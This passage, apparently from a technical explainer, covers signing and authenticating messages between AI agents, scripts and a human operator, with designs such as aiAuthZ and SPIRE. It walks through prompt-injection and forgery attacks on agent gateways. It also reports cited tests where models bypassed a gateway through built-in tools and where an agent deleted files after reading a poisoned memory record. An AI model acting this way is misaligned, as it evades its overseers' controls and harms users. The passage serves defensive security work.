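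In the version that introduced the label, the code that sends prompts between sessions filled it in, so the model did not have to label its own prompt. But the label was optional in requests to the gateway, and another program with access to the gateway could apparently have left it out. OpenClaw's code change restricted the label to a fixed list of values but added no check that the value was true, so the gateway was still receiving a self-declared tag.

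*Sessions*, a set of third-party notes on OpenClaw's code, lists three origins for input: external users, other sessions and the system itself. OpenClaw also identifies sessions that belong to scheduled jobs. These distinctions could help an investigator find out what prompted a message, but they describe the model's input. M3, which bypasses the model, would have no such label.

OpenClaw comes closer to labeling outgoing messages in how it handles automation results. It keeps delivered results in the conversation history under the role "assistant", with the label `openclaw / automation-result`. The label would help someone reading the history tell a message like M2 from one the model wrote, but an operator who only looks at the phone may not see it.

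Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records more about how each step of its work started. *What launched this turn?*, a developer's analysis of transcripts from version 2.1.150, describes four fields that the software adds to the model's messages:

- `attributionAgent` names the type of subagent, a helper agent that handles part of a task.
- `attributionMcpServer` and `attributionMcpTool` name an external tool and the server that provides it. The tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools and data.
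- `attributionSkill` names the skill in use, which is a packaged set of instructions for a kind of task.

The developer found `attributionAgent` on 10,291 lines from subagents and on none from the main agent. `attributionSkill` appeared on 4,785 lines from subagents and 1,895 from the main agent, so it can't be used to identify a subagent's lines, but the separate `isSidechain` field can. The tool fields appeared on roughly half of the model's messages in a sequence of tool use, and the developer had not worked out exactly what triggers them. These are one person's observations, and the fields may change in later versions.

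Because Claude Code adds the fields outside the model's text, a prompt injection can't falsify them just by changing what the model writes. But the transcripts are ordinary files in the user's home directory, and other programs under the same account can normally edit them. Similar fields on the home server might show that the agent had used an email tool shortly before it wrote M4, but not whether the email had supplied the request.

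### Metadata channels outside the agent's control

In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such records entirely outside the agent's control. They work at Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, and present its Agentic Data Plane, a system that controls how agents access data and send messages. Metadata is information about a message or a piece of data, such as who sent it. An out-of-band channel carries metadata separately from the data the agent handles.

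They define such a channel as one that the agent can neither read nor write, that follows fixed configuration rather than a model's judgment, and that works across different systems, so that an agent doesn't have to pass its own identity from one to the next.

Akidau and colleagues treat the model, the agent's runtime process and external tools as untrusted. They trust the gateways, the identity provider, the transcript store and the message broker, which passes messages between programs. By this standard, the labels in OpenClaw and Claude Code are not strong evidence, because the runtime writes them. The home server's separate gateway fits the proposal better, as long as the agent can't change the gateway or its table.

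The Redpanda team demonstrated the system with three agents that manage investment accounts. One agent looks for market news, another recommends trades and a third places the orders. Each has its own credential for the messaging system, and access rules determine where it can send messages. The agent that places orders, for example, can't approve them. The infrastructure records each model call, tool call and message, so the agents don't report their own actions.

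This resembles the home server setup, with credentials instead of user IDs, but it also works when the agents run on different machines. Malicious code inside an agent's process could still use that agent's credential. The design limits what the code could do, but the record would attribute the code's messages to the agent.

The paper reports no tests against attackers, and one of its claims looks too strong. Trades above a set value need a person's approval, and the infrastructure decides whether approval is needed after the agent recommends a trade. Akidau and colleagues conclude that an agent can't avoid approval by misreporting the value. But they describe the estimated value as part of the agent's recommendation and don't explain how the infrastructure would get an independent figure, so an agent that described a $50,000 order as a $500 one might still avoid approval.

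## Signing each message with its writer's own key

A tag based on user IDs depends on one machine's kernel and on the gateway that queried it. If every writer connects to a gateway on the same home server, such a tag may be enough. A signature adds protection when a message crosses machines or waits in shared storage, and it lets someone check the message later.

If the family moves the backup script to a separate storage device, the home server's kernel can identify the local program that receives M2 from the network, but it can't identify which program on the storage device wrote it.

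Encrypting the connection solves only part of this problem. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that transport encryption stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. A program with access to the queue could then change the message before the receiver reads it, without the receiver noticing. A signature stays with the message through every queue and relay.

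A signature also helps an investigator who wants to know, six months later, whether the backup script sent M2. The investigator can repeat the check using the message, the signature and the script's public key, whereas with only a kernel-based tag they would have to trust the gateway's log.

When agents communicate directly within one trust zone, a group of systems under the same security rules, AWS considers the connection's encryption and authentication sufficient in most cases, without message signatures. By the same reasoning, an operator whose writers all use a local socket can skip signatures if nobody will need to check the messages later.

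### What the envelope contains

An envelope is the set of fields sent with a message's text, such as the writer's name and the time. Without a signature, these fields are no more trustworthy than self-declared tags. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from forged messages, reports that realistic forged envelopes were associated with more successful attacks, but it does not extend its conclusions to signed envelopes.

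A signed envelope for M2 could have nine fields:

| Field | Value for M2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | `backup-script` | Names the process that wrote the message |
| Key identifier | `backup-key-1` | Selects the public key for the check |
| Message identifier | A random 128-bit number | Lets a reply or a log entry refer to this exact message |
| Recipient | `family-operator` | Names the person or team the message is for |
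| Message type | `alert` | Separates alerts from questions and requests |
| Creation time | November 18, 2026, 03:00:07 | Shows when the writer signed the message |
| Expiry time | November 19, 2026, 03:00:07 | Sets the latest time for delivery |
| Sequence number | 212 | Counts the messages signed with this key |
| Body hash | The SHA-256 hash of M2's text | Ties the envelope to this text |

If messages can have attachments, the body hash has to cover them too. Otherwise, an attacker could leave M2's text alone and replace an attached log with a malicious file.

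A hash can also reveal a predictable message. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of requests to language models, warns that an observer could guess a short request by hashing likely texts until one matches. "Backup failed at 03:00" would be easy to guess. An operator who shares envelopes without the message texts should have writers add a random value to each text before hashing it, and store that value with the text.

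*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a similar envelope for messages between agents, using an invented medical reimbursement claim that passes between four programs. Each request has a signed envelope with the sender, receiver, message identifier, time, a nonce (a random value used only once), a hash of the text and a hash of selected metadata. The signature does not cover the other metadata, so an attacker could change it without causing the check to fail. An operator's gateway should therefore ignore every unsigned field, including a display name.

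### Signing and checking a message

A signature covers exact bytes, so a signature on `{"type":"alert","sequence":212}` won't verify on `{"sequence": 212, "type": "alert"}`, even though the two contain the same information. The writer and the gateway therefore need one fixed way to turn the envelope into bytes.

The published standard RFC 8785 does this for JSON by fixing field order, spacing and number format. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) uses it in a protocol that records which person authorized an agent's task and which agents then passed it on. The home server can use it too, with times written as whole seconds so that the two programs can't round them differently.

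In the steps below, *E* is the envelope, *sk* is the writer's private key, *pk* is the matching public key, and ∥ means joining two strings of bytes. The writer signs a message as follows:

1. Encode the text as UTF-8, a standard way to store text as bytes, and compute its SHA-256 hash.
2. Add one to the sequence number and save the new number to disk.
3. Fill in the nine fields of *E*.
4. Compute *b* = "operator-message-v1" ∥ RFC8785(*E*).
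5. Compute *s* = Sign(*sk*, *b*).
6. Submit *E*, the text and *s* to the gateway.

The fixed label in step 4 prevents a signature made for one purpose from being accepted for another. If the backup script also signs its backup files with this key, an attacker can't present one of those signatures as a message signature.

The gateway has a table of public keys that the operator has approved. For each key, the table gives the writer's name, the signature method and the message types that the writer may send. The gateway then does the following:

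1. Reject the message if the signature or any field is missing, or if the envelope has extra fields.
2. Look up the key identifier in the table. Reject the message if the key is not there or belongs to a different writer.
3. Rebuild *b* from *E* and reject the message unless Verify(*pk*, *b*, *s*) succeeds.
4. Hash the text and reject the message if the result differs from the body hash.
5. Reject the message if it names a different recipient or has a type that this writer may not send.
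6. Reject the message if its creation time is more than five seconds in the future or its expiry time has passed.
7. Reject the message if its sequence number is not higher than the last one accepted for this key. Otherwise, save the new number and store the message for delivery in a single database transaction. If the new number skips any, warn the operator.
8. Send the text that passed the checks.

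The gateway must not update its stored sequence number until the other checks succeed. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a forged message with the number 1,000,000, and the gateway would reject the backup script's real messages as too old. In Donno and colleagues' scheme, the receiver likewise marks a nonce as used only after the signature and the other request checks pass.

The five-second limit in step 6 comes from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026). Leong found that a program for checking records in an agent's memory rejected records older than 300 seconds but accepted one dated 600 seconds in the future, because its age was negative. Leong fixed the flaw by rejecting any record dated more than five seconds ahead. An attacker would have needed the signing key to exploit it.

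In step 8, the gateway has to send the same bytes it checked. If it rereads the file before sending, an attacker could swap the text after the check. Leong's test has a related gap. It passes a record's text to the checker but builds the model's input separately from the original string, so it can't show that only checked text reaches the model.

### Which field or rule stops each attack

| Attack | Example | What stops it |
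|---|---|---|
| Replay | The attacker submits last month's M1 again | The sequence number, and the expiry time |
| Tag copied to another body | The attacker puts M2's envelope and signature on M3's text | The body hash |
| Redirected message | The attacker sends M1 to a different person | The recipient field |
| Removed signature | The attacker submits M3 unsigned | The rule that the gateway rejects unsigned messages |
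| Deleted message | The attacker removes M2 from the queue | Nothing prevents this, but a gap in the sequence numbers can reveal it |
| Changed writer or type | The attacker relabels an alert as a request | The signature, which covers both fields |

**Replay.** An old copy of M1 could do damage because the operator might answer "delete them" about a folder whose contents have since changed. The sequence number stops the copy if the gateway keeps a record of the last number it accepted. In the system that Donno and colleagues tested, each receiver kept its list of used nonces in memory and lost it on restart. The researchers did not test what happens when two copies arrive at the same time. A gateway can avoid both problems by storing the number on disk and checking and updating it in one transaction.

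The expiry time protects against an attacker who holds a message back and delivers it later. If the attacker removes M1 from the queue before the gateway sees it and puts it back three weeks later, the signature is still valid and the sequence number may still be new. The gateway would then reject M1 only because it had expired.

The right expiry time depends on the message. M2 should stay valid through a night without an internet connection, while a question about an urgent purchase might need to expire within minutes. Dalugoda sets a default of 24 hours for authorization tokens and recommends an expiry time of minutes where security matters more.

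The recipient field matters most when one agent serves several people. An attacker who can't forge a question might still redirect a genuine one to whoever is most likely to say yes. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes a related protection for traffic between an agent and a language model. Its encryption layer includes the session, the turn and the direction of each message, so an intermediary can't replay a message or splice it into another exchange.

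If an operator adds signatures one writer at a time and lets older scripts keep sending unsigned messages, the attacker could submit M3 unsigned as well. Until every script can sign, the gateway can give the older ones their own restricted route, as long as their messages can't appear under a signed writer's name.

An attacker who wants to hide a failed backup can delete M2. The gateway would detect that number 212 was missing when number 213 arrived. But if the script writes only when a backup fails, number 213 might not arrive for months. The script could instead sign a short message after every backup, and the gateway would record the message without forwarding it. If no message arrived by 04:00, the gateway would warn the operator.

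A missing number may come from a crash rather than an attack, because the script saves its new number before it signs the message. The gateway should therefore accept number 213 when 212 is missing, and issue a warning. If it waited for 212, an attacker could block all of the script's later messages by deleting that one.

Linking messages together doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Dalugoda's protocol, each new entry's signature also covers all earlier entries, so removing one from the middle breaks the signatures that follow. But no later signature covers the last entry, so an attacker can remove it and leave a shorter chain that still verifies.

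Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks on their system, including impersonating the sender, changing the text and replaying a request. The system rejected 14. It missed one that added a permission to a step in a chain of delegated authority, because the program that checked the chain looked at the order of the participants but not their permissions.

They also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The system rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate requests. Because the checks always give the same result for the same input, these numbers show that the program worked as designed, but not how it would perform against new attacks.

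### Shared keys and public keys

A message authentication code could replace the signature in this design, but anyone who can check the code can also forge it. Donno and colleagues tested this in a part of their system where several participants shared a key. A program acting for the hospital received an authorization for up to €120, changed the amount to €9,000 and computed a new valid code. It then signed the request with its own key. The insurer's program accepted the request, although the patient's program had never authorized that amount.

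If each writer on the home server had a different authentication key and only the gateway held all the keys, one writer could not forge another's messages. That can be enough on one machine with a trusted gateway. It works less well if a phone or an outside investigator also has to check messages, since each would need the secret keys.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem, because the gateway, a phone and an archive need only the public key to check a signature. Donno and colleagues used Ed25519, a common signature method. All of their security checks together took a median of 5.11 milliseconds on one computer, not counting network time. An operator would not notice that delay in a message about a failed backup.

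Public-key signatures identify a writer only if each writer has its own key. In version 0.1 of Dalugoda's protocol, every entry is signed with the same key, which belongs to whoever issued the original authorization. A valid signature therefore doesn't show which agent added the entry. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

Organizations that use agents commonly run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to online services. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organizations that do this. API keys are not signing keys, but an organization whose agents shared a signing key in the same way would not be able to tell their messages apart.

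### The four messages with signatures

With separate private keys for the reasoning process and the backup script, M1 and M2 pass every check.

The attacker behind M3 can write to the queue but has neither key. The gateway stops each version of the attack:

| What the attacker submits | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| M3 with no signature | Step 1, because the signature is missing |
| M3 signed with a new key of the attacker's own | Step 2, because the operator has not approved the key |
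| M3's text with M2's envelope and signature | Step 4, because the body hash belongs to M2's text |
| The same, with the body hash changed to fit M3 | Step 3, because the signature covers the old hash |
| An old copy of M1, unchanged | Step 6 or 7, because it has expired or its number is too low |

M3 fails these checks because the attacker can't produce a signature from an approved writer. The checks don't examine the link in M3 or the wording of its request, so it would also fail if it contained a harmless weather report.

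M4 passes because the reasoning process wrote and signed it. Its text, recipient and time are correct, and its sequence number is the next in order. Its message type may be correct too, since the reasoning process has to be able to send requests such as M1.

Leong measured a similar problem with records in an agent's memory. A trusted program signed records that contained an attacker's instruction to delete files, and the checker accepted them because the signatures were valid. When the agent also had permission to delete files in the folder the attacker named, it deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. This rate doesn't carry over to M4, where the model passes the attacker's request on to a person instead of acting on it, but the signature check fails to help for the same reason.

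### aiAuthZ

The nearest tested design is aiAuthZ, the security software from Kodathala. It works in the opposite direction, signing messages from a user to an agent so that an outsider can't give the agent orders in the user's name. Its gateway runs on a separate machine and decides which tool calls the agent may make:

1. The user's software computes an authentication code over five fields: the user identifier, the session identifier, a SHA-256 hash of the message, a nonce and the time. It sorts the field names and removes spaces so that both sides use the same bytes.
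2. The gateway rejects the message if the time falls outside a 300-second window or the code is wrong.
3. The gateway checks that it has not seen the nonce before and records it in the same operation, so two copies sent at the same moment can't both pass.
4. The first verified message ties the session to its user. The gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session.
5. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime has to include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway then applies that user's permissions.

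An attacker's text can still influence the model. But if a stranger writes "the owner has approved this" in a chat, the gateway applies the stranger's permissions.

Kodathala's test of 15 models, which showed that refusal rates vary widely, also measured whether the gateway blocked attacks. Kodathala ran each of the eight scenarios five times per model and counted an attack as attempted if the model requested the dangerous tool call at least once. The gateway blocked every attempted call, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds.

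This is weak evidence for the signatures themselves, because Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner, and the rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The paper acknowledges that a rule against using a tool would be expected to block it.

Kodathala tested the value of identity more directly by applying three sets of rules to nine cases from the *Agents of Chaos* experiment. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only what each tool call would do blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner and asked for an action the owner was allowed to take. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs for this comparison, so the results don't rank the original products.

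In a separate banking test, the signatures made no difference. The attacker's text reached the model while the real user was active, much as in M4, so every tool call had the real user's permissions. The gateway used a list of approved payees to block seven harmful calls, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

#### Receipts that survive a screenshot

When aiAuthZ accepts a message, it issues what Kodathala calls a receipt, a QR code containing the user identifier, the message identifier, a hash of the content and a shortened authentication code. The receipt records that a particular user's message passed the checks, but not whether a tool ran or what it returned.

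The receipt is meant to remain verifiable after someone forwards or screenshots it. Kodathala tested 25 receipts in eight conditions: unchanged, saved as a JPEG at four quality levels, reduced to half size, screenshotted, and cropped by 10%. On average, 94% verified. The rate was 92% for unchanged images and all four JPEG levels, 96% for screenshots and cropped images, and 100% for reduced ones. Since two of the 25 unchanged images failed, damage during handling can't explain all the failures.

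For comparison, Kodathala attached an ordinary Ed25519 signature to the image file. The signature verified on every unchanged file and failed in all seven other conditions, because even a small change to an image changes its bytes. The checker also rejected all 25 receipts made with the wrong key.

An operator could have the same problem with signed text. If someone in the family forwards a screenshot of M1, the picture doesn't contain the original envelope or signature. A QR code could preserve them, but it would carry the message's text only as a hash, so anyone checking it would need the exact text too. With aiAuthZ's authentication codes, the checker would also need access to the secret key.

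#### What aiAuthZ leaves open

Kodathala lists several limits of the gateway. It doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the model, and it can't control tools that the runtime calls without consulting it. In tests with two runtimes, the model bypassed the gateway by using the built-in tools when both were available. A series of permitted calls can also produce a harmful result. If several gateway processes don't share their list of used nonces, an attacker can replay a message to a process that hasn't seen it.

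Because aiAuthZ uses shared keys, its gateway could forge a user's message. The operator may be satisfied with the gateway's records, but an outsider who doesn't trust the gateway can't treat them as proof that a user sent a particular message. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for anyone who needs that proof.

An operator would have to adapt the same five fields for messages from an agent. They include no sequence number, so a deleted message would leave no trace. The 300-second window suits a person typing to an agent, but it would reject M2 if the gateway were down for ten minutes after the backup failed.

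### AWS's guidance and the Moltbook tool

AWS recommends public-key signatures for messages between agents. The sending agent signs the message with AWS's key management service, attaches the signature as metadata, and puts the message in the queue. The receiving agent uses the same service to verify the signature before acting on the message. AWS also advises developers to set alarms for unusual key use, such as a sudden rise in signing, which might mean an agent is stuck in a loop.

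But AWS recommends one set of keys for each trust zone instead of one for each writer. This limits the damage if a key leaks, but it conflicts with AWS's claim that a signature proves which agent sent a message. If the reasoning process and the backup script were in the same zone, M1 and M2 would be signed with the same key. The guidance also doesn't specify which fields to sign or include a step for detecting replays, so a developer could follow it exactly and still accept an old message.

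ClawHub's *Moltbook Signed Posts*, an add-on for OpenClaw agents, has more serious gaps. It signs posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with Ed25519 as a safeguard against leaked Moltbook tokens. The agent keeps a private key on its own machine, publishes the public key in its profile and on Twitter, and adds the time, the signature and the public key to the end of each post.

The signature covers only the time and the post's content, not the author's name, the forum, any recipient, a message identifier, an expiry time or a sequence number. Someone could copy a signed post into a different discussion, where the same words might mean something else, and the signature would still verify.

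A signed time can help prevent replay only if the reader rejects old posts, and the published instructions for checking a signature don't include that step. The tool's documentation nevertheless claims that the time "prevents replay". In a security review of the tool, ClawHub found that this claim was overstated and that an old post might still verify.

The public key at the end of each post can also mislead readers. An impostor can sign a false post with a new key and print that key below it, and the signature will verify. Moltbook doesn't check signatures, so readers have to compare the key by hand with one they obtained elsewhere. An attacker with a stolen token can also post without a signature, which would look suspicious only to readers who knew that the agent always signs.

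The table compares the three designs with the nine-field envelope:

| Envelope field | Kodathala's aiAuthZ | Donno and colleagues | Moltbook tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Signed (user) | Signed | Not signed |
| Key identifier | None | None | Public key printed, not signed |
| Message identifier | Signed nonce | Signed, plus a nonce | None |
| Recipient | Signed session identifier only | Signed | None |
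| Message type | None | No separate field | None |
| Creation time | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Expiry time | None; the gateway applies a 300-second window | None; the receiver checks the request's age | None |
| Sequence number | None | None | None |
| Body | Signed hash | Signed hash | Signed in full |

None of the three has a sequence number, so none can reveal a deleted message through a gap in the count.

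### How many deployed agents sign

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed 30 widely used agents and found one that cryptographically signs its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. They relied on public information and developers' comments and did not test the agents. The review runs to the end of 2025, so other agents may have added signatures since.

ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites with HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a web request. A website can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that a signed request can also contain a label that makes it look like ordinary traffic from the Chrome browser. A website that relied on this label instead of the signature would misidentify the agent.

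These signatures help websites recognize an agent but don't help the agent's operator tell M1 from M3. The review found one agent in 30 that signs its web requests, but doesn't report any that sign messages to their operators with a separate key for each writer.

No published study appears to have measured that kind of signing. Leong's work on agent memory comes close. One version of its design puts a writer identifier and a sequence counter in each signed record, and accepts the record only if the counter has the expected value. But Leong's main test used a version without a counter, which relied on a time limit, a list of used records and a chain of hashes.

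That version rejected all 750 bad records, which were forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned. Like the repeated tests by Donno and colleagues, this result confirms that fixed checks worked on the attacks they were built for. Leong's records also went to a model, not a person. It remains unknown how often a real gateway would reject a genuine message like M2 because of a wrong clock or a lost counter. It is also unknown whether operators who received signed messages would believe fewer false ones.

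## Where the keys are kept and what a signature proves

The gateway's signature checks work only if no other process can use a writer's private key. On the home server as first described, every process can, because all of them run under one account and Linux applies file permissions to accounts, not to programs.

If the operator creates a key file for the backup script and makes it readable only by its owner, the tampered add-on behind M3 can still read it, because the add-on runs as that owner. It can then fill in an envelope in the backup script's name and sign M3 with the script's real key, and the message passes every check. The add-on can also update the file that stores the script's sequence number, so the script's next alert doesn't repeat a number and expose the forgery.

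A separate key file for each writer wouldn't help, because the add-on can read all of them. A passphrase wouldn't help much either. The backup script runs at 03:00 with nobody there to type it, so the passphrase would have to be stored on the same machine.

The key can also leak through the backup. If the nightly run copies the key file to the storage provider, anyone who gets into that account has the key. M3 is a request for that account's password.

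Once each writer has its own account, the kernel stops the add-on from reading the backup script's key file. The operator then has to choose where to keep the key.

### Three places for a key

A private key can be stored in the writer's process, in a separate signing service, or in hardware. The hardware option is a chip that computes signatures internally and never releases the key, such as the Trusted Platform Module in many PCs or the Secure Enclave in Apple's computers. The table shows how each choice affects someone trying to forge M2.

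| Where the key is | What the attacker must control | What the attacker keeps after losing access |
|---|---|---|
| The backup script's process or key file | Any process that can read the file or the script's memory | A copy of the key, which works from any computer until the gateway stops accepting it |
| A signing service under its own account | A process that the service mistakes for the backup script, or the service itself | Messages signed earlier, plus the key if the attacker took over the service |
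| Hardware | Any process that can ask the chip to use the key | Messages signed earlier, but no copy of the key |

Storing a key in hardware prevents it from being copied, but a process that is allowed to use the key can still misuse it. A chip can require a fingerprint or a touch for each signature. That would suit a person, but an agent may need to sign a report of a failed backup at night, when nobody is awake to approve it.

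Josh Waldrep develops Pipelock, a security proxy that inspects an agent's traffic and signs records of it. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep argues that keeping the signer separate from the agent matters more than the cryptography. If the agent holds the key, an attacker who controls the agent can also influence what it signs. A separate process signs a record of what it observed, so the record can be accurate even when the request is bad.

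Waldrep is promoting a product, but he is open about its limits. If an operator runs Pipelock under the agent's own user ID, the separation disappears. He also describes a stronger arrangement, in which a party outside the operator's systems holds the key, but says he has not built it yet.

The argument only partly applies to messages. Pipelock can observe a web request as it passes, but a signing service that receives M1 can observe only that the reasoning process submitted some text, not how the text came about.

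### Deriving every key from one master secret

An operator with many writers may prefer to store one master secret *K* and compute the other keys from it:

*k*ᵥ = HMAC-SHA-256(*K*, *v*)

HMAC, a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function, combines a secret, *K*, with a writer's name, *v*, such as "backup-script". The 32-byte result can serve as that writer's Ed25519 private key. The calculation works in only one direction, so someone who steals the backup script's key can't use it to recover *K* or compute the reasoning process's key.

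Anyone who has *K* can compute every writer's key. If each writer reads *K* at startup and derives its own key, the attacker behind M3 can sign as any writer after compromising just one. A separate process could keep *K* and give each writer only its own key, but an attacker could then target that process instead. A leak of *K* also forces the operator to replace every key at once.

A hierarchy of certificates has a similar weak point. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes one for companies that serve AI models. A root key signs the keys for each family of models, and those keys certify short-lived keys that sign individual outputs. Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the root key could forge the entire chain, and recommends protecting the root key with special hardware and procedures that require several people.

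A thief with a root key can create new keys but can't compute the existing private ones, so a gateway that accepts only keys the operator has listed would reject the thief's new keys. On a home server with a few writers, independent random keys are simpler than either scheme.

### A signing service has to identify its caller

A signing service can keep its keys secret and still fail to prove who wrote a message. For example, a service on the home server might accept a text and a writer's name from any local process and return a signature made with that writer's key. The attacker behind M3 could send it the text of M3 and the name "backup-script", and the gateway would accept the signed message even though no key had leaked. Cryptographers call this kind of service a signing oracle.

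The service therefore has to work out who is asking before it signs:

1. It gets the caller's user ID from the kernel, as the gateway does for a message that arrives through a socket.
2. It looks up the one key that this account may use, and ignores any writer's name in the request.
3. It checks that the writer may send this type of message.
4. It computes the hash of the text and fills in the writer, the time and the sequence number.
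5. It signs the envelope and logs the request.

The fourth step matters because a caller that supplies a finished hash could get a signature on anything. A caller that supplies the time could also collect signatures dated next month and use them after the operator has removed the caller from the machine.

After these steps, the service has identified the writer in the same way as a gateway that uses no signatures, so on one machine it doesn't identify writers any better. It helps with checks made later or on other machines.

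### How SPIRE identifies a process

Companies with many machines need to do this at a larger scale. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving identities to programs, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine, which it calls an agent, although no AI is involved. On the home server it would work like this:

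1. The operator registers a rule, for example that a process with user ID 1002 has the identity `spiffe://home.example/backup-script`.
2. The backup script connects to the SPIRE agent through a Unix socket. It sends no password and doesn't state its name.
3. The SPIRE agent gets the script's process ID from the kernel and uses it to look up other properties, such as the user ID, the group and, if the operator has turned this on, the path and SHA-256 hash of the executable.
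4. It compares these properties with the rules. A process has to match every property in a rule.
5. It returns a private key and a short-lived certificate for the matching identity, and replaces them before they expire.

SPIRE calls steps 3 and 4 workload attestation. With these steps, a program doesn't need one secret to prove that it should receive another. To guard against reused process IDs, SPIRE tracks the calling process and checks that it is still the same one.

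The rules are only as precise as the properties they use. The backup script's executable is Bash, so a rule based on the executable's hash would also match every other Bash script. A rule based on the user ID or the systemd unit would distinguish it better. SPIRE also can't tell the writers apart if they all have the same account and the same kind of executable.

Because SPIRE gives the private key to the writer, code that takes over the backup script can still copy the key. The certificates last an hour by default, so a copied key is useful only briefly. An attacker who controls the SPIRE server can issue any identity, which makes the server a single point of failure, like the master secret.

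Short-lived certificates suit live connections better than messages. M2 might wait in the queue all night, long after its certificate expires. The gateway would then need a trustworthy record of when M2 arrived, and an investigator would need both that record and the old certificate. For a single home server, a small signing service with a table of user IDs is probably enough.

### A hardware key for each agent

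One developer published a set-up that signs code changes and documents on a Mac, with a separate Secure Enclave key for each coding agent and one for the developer. The developer's key needs a fingerprint every time, but the agents' keys don't, because the agents have to sign when nobody is present.

The set-up chooses a key by reading the agent's session identifier from an environment variable. An earlier version used the most recently changed session file instead, and mislabeled work when two agents ran at once. The variable fixed that bug, but another process under the same account could also set it. Since the agents' keys can be used without a fingerprint, hostile code could request a signature in an agent's name without reading the key.

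If the program that connects to the Secure Enclave isn't running, the set-up signs code changes with an ordinary key file and lets documents go through unsigned. The checking tool accepts both the hardware key and the file key for each agent, so an attacker who can read the developer's files could copy the file key instead of attacking the Secure Enclave.

The developer chose this because they judged that a blocked code change does more harm than a missing signature. That is defensible for a record of who wrote what, but it would be a mistake for messages to an operator, because an attacker could disable the signing hardware and then send M3 unsigned.

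Blocking every unsigned message is also a problem, because the operator would never see M2. A gateway can avoid both outcomes by refusing the unsigned text and sending a fixed warning instead, such as "The backup script tried to send a message at 03:00 but could not sign it." The attacker could trigger this warning but couldn't put a link in it.

### Replacing and revoking keys

An operator should replace keys on a schedule, because a thief may copy one without leaving a trace. Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign outputs at least once a month. Under the proposal, the key's owner publishes the new public key before using it, keeps the old one available for 30 days so that people can check recent outputs, and then archives it.

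On the home server, the gateway can accept both `backup-key-1` and `backup-key-2` for slightly more than a day, because M2 expires after 24 hours. It then stops accepting messages signed with the old key but keeps its public half for investigators.

The sequence numbers count messages separately for each key, so if an attacker deletes the last message signed with the old key, the numbers after the changeover show no gap. The first message under the new key should therefore include the old key's final number.

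The operator also has to add the new public key to the gateway's table without relying on the old key for authorization. If a signature from the old key were enough to enroll a new one, a thief who had the old key could enroll their own and keep access after the replacement.

Revoking a key means withdrawing it before it expires, usually because it was stolen. In Sharif's proposal, the provider removes the key from its published list and posts a signed notice. Anyone checking an output must then reject signatures from that key. A phone with a saved copy of the list would keep accepting them until it updated the copy, and the proposal sets no limit on how long that may take.

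Messages dated before the theft are harder to verify, because whoever has the stolen key can write any date into a new envelope. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would also reject the real M2. An investigator needs independent evidence of when each message existed, such as the gateway's log of arrivals or a signed time from an outside timestamping service.

### What the label "reasoning process" establishes

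If the operator has done all of this well, a valid signature on M1 under the reasoning process's key proves that a process with access to that key requested a signature on exactly those bytes, but not that a language model wrote them.

Besides passing on a model's reply, the reasoning process can send fixed error messages, fill in templates or combine several replies. A bug or a tampered library could make it sign text that no model produced.

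In addition to a signature, the runtime can store a record of each model call, with hashes of the request and response, the model's name, the time and the response's identifier, and link M1 to that record. The record would be the runtime's statement that specific bytes came back from a specific call, and M2 would have no such record.

This is useful evidence if the operator trusts the runtime. The runtime connects to the model provider over TLS, the encryption that secures web traffic, and checks the provider's certificate, which gives it good evidence that the response is real. But it can't prove this to anyone else, because TLS protects the data with secret keys that both ends share. A dishonest runtime could therefore construct a response that looks just as authentic in a saved transcript.

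An outsider would need evidence from the provider itself. Two large providers already attach something called a signature to their models' output, but it may not provide that evidence.

### The signatures on reasoning blocks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's API returns this reasoning in separate blocks, each with a `signature` field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The runtime sends the field back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it and verify that Claude generated the block.

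M1 would get little from this because the signature belongs to the reasoning block, and the text block with the answer has none in Anthropic's examples. The readable part of a reasoning block is either empty or a summary written by a different model. If a runtime puts its own text into an empty block and sends it back, Anthropic's servers ignore the text and use the encrypted copy.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the signature directly. The company tells developers not to interpret the field and describes no public key for it. After experimenting with these blocks, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the field, despite its name, appears to contain no public-key signature. It looks like authenticated encryption, in which the same secret key is used to encrypt the data and detect changes to it. As with a message authentication code,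 anyone who can check such a block can also create one.

Green also sent back unaltered blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI in different conversations and from different accounts. Both companies' servers accepted them, which suggests that each company used a single key for all its customers. In one test, an OpenAI model repeated a number that appeared only in a block from another account. Because blocks can be reused this way, they are poor evidence of who had which conversation.

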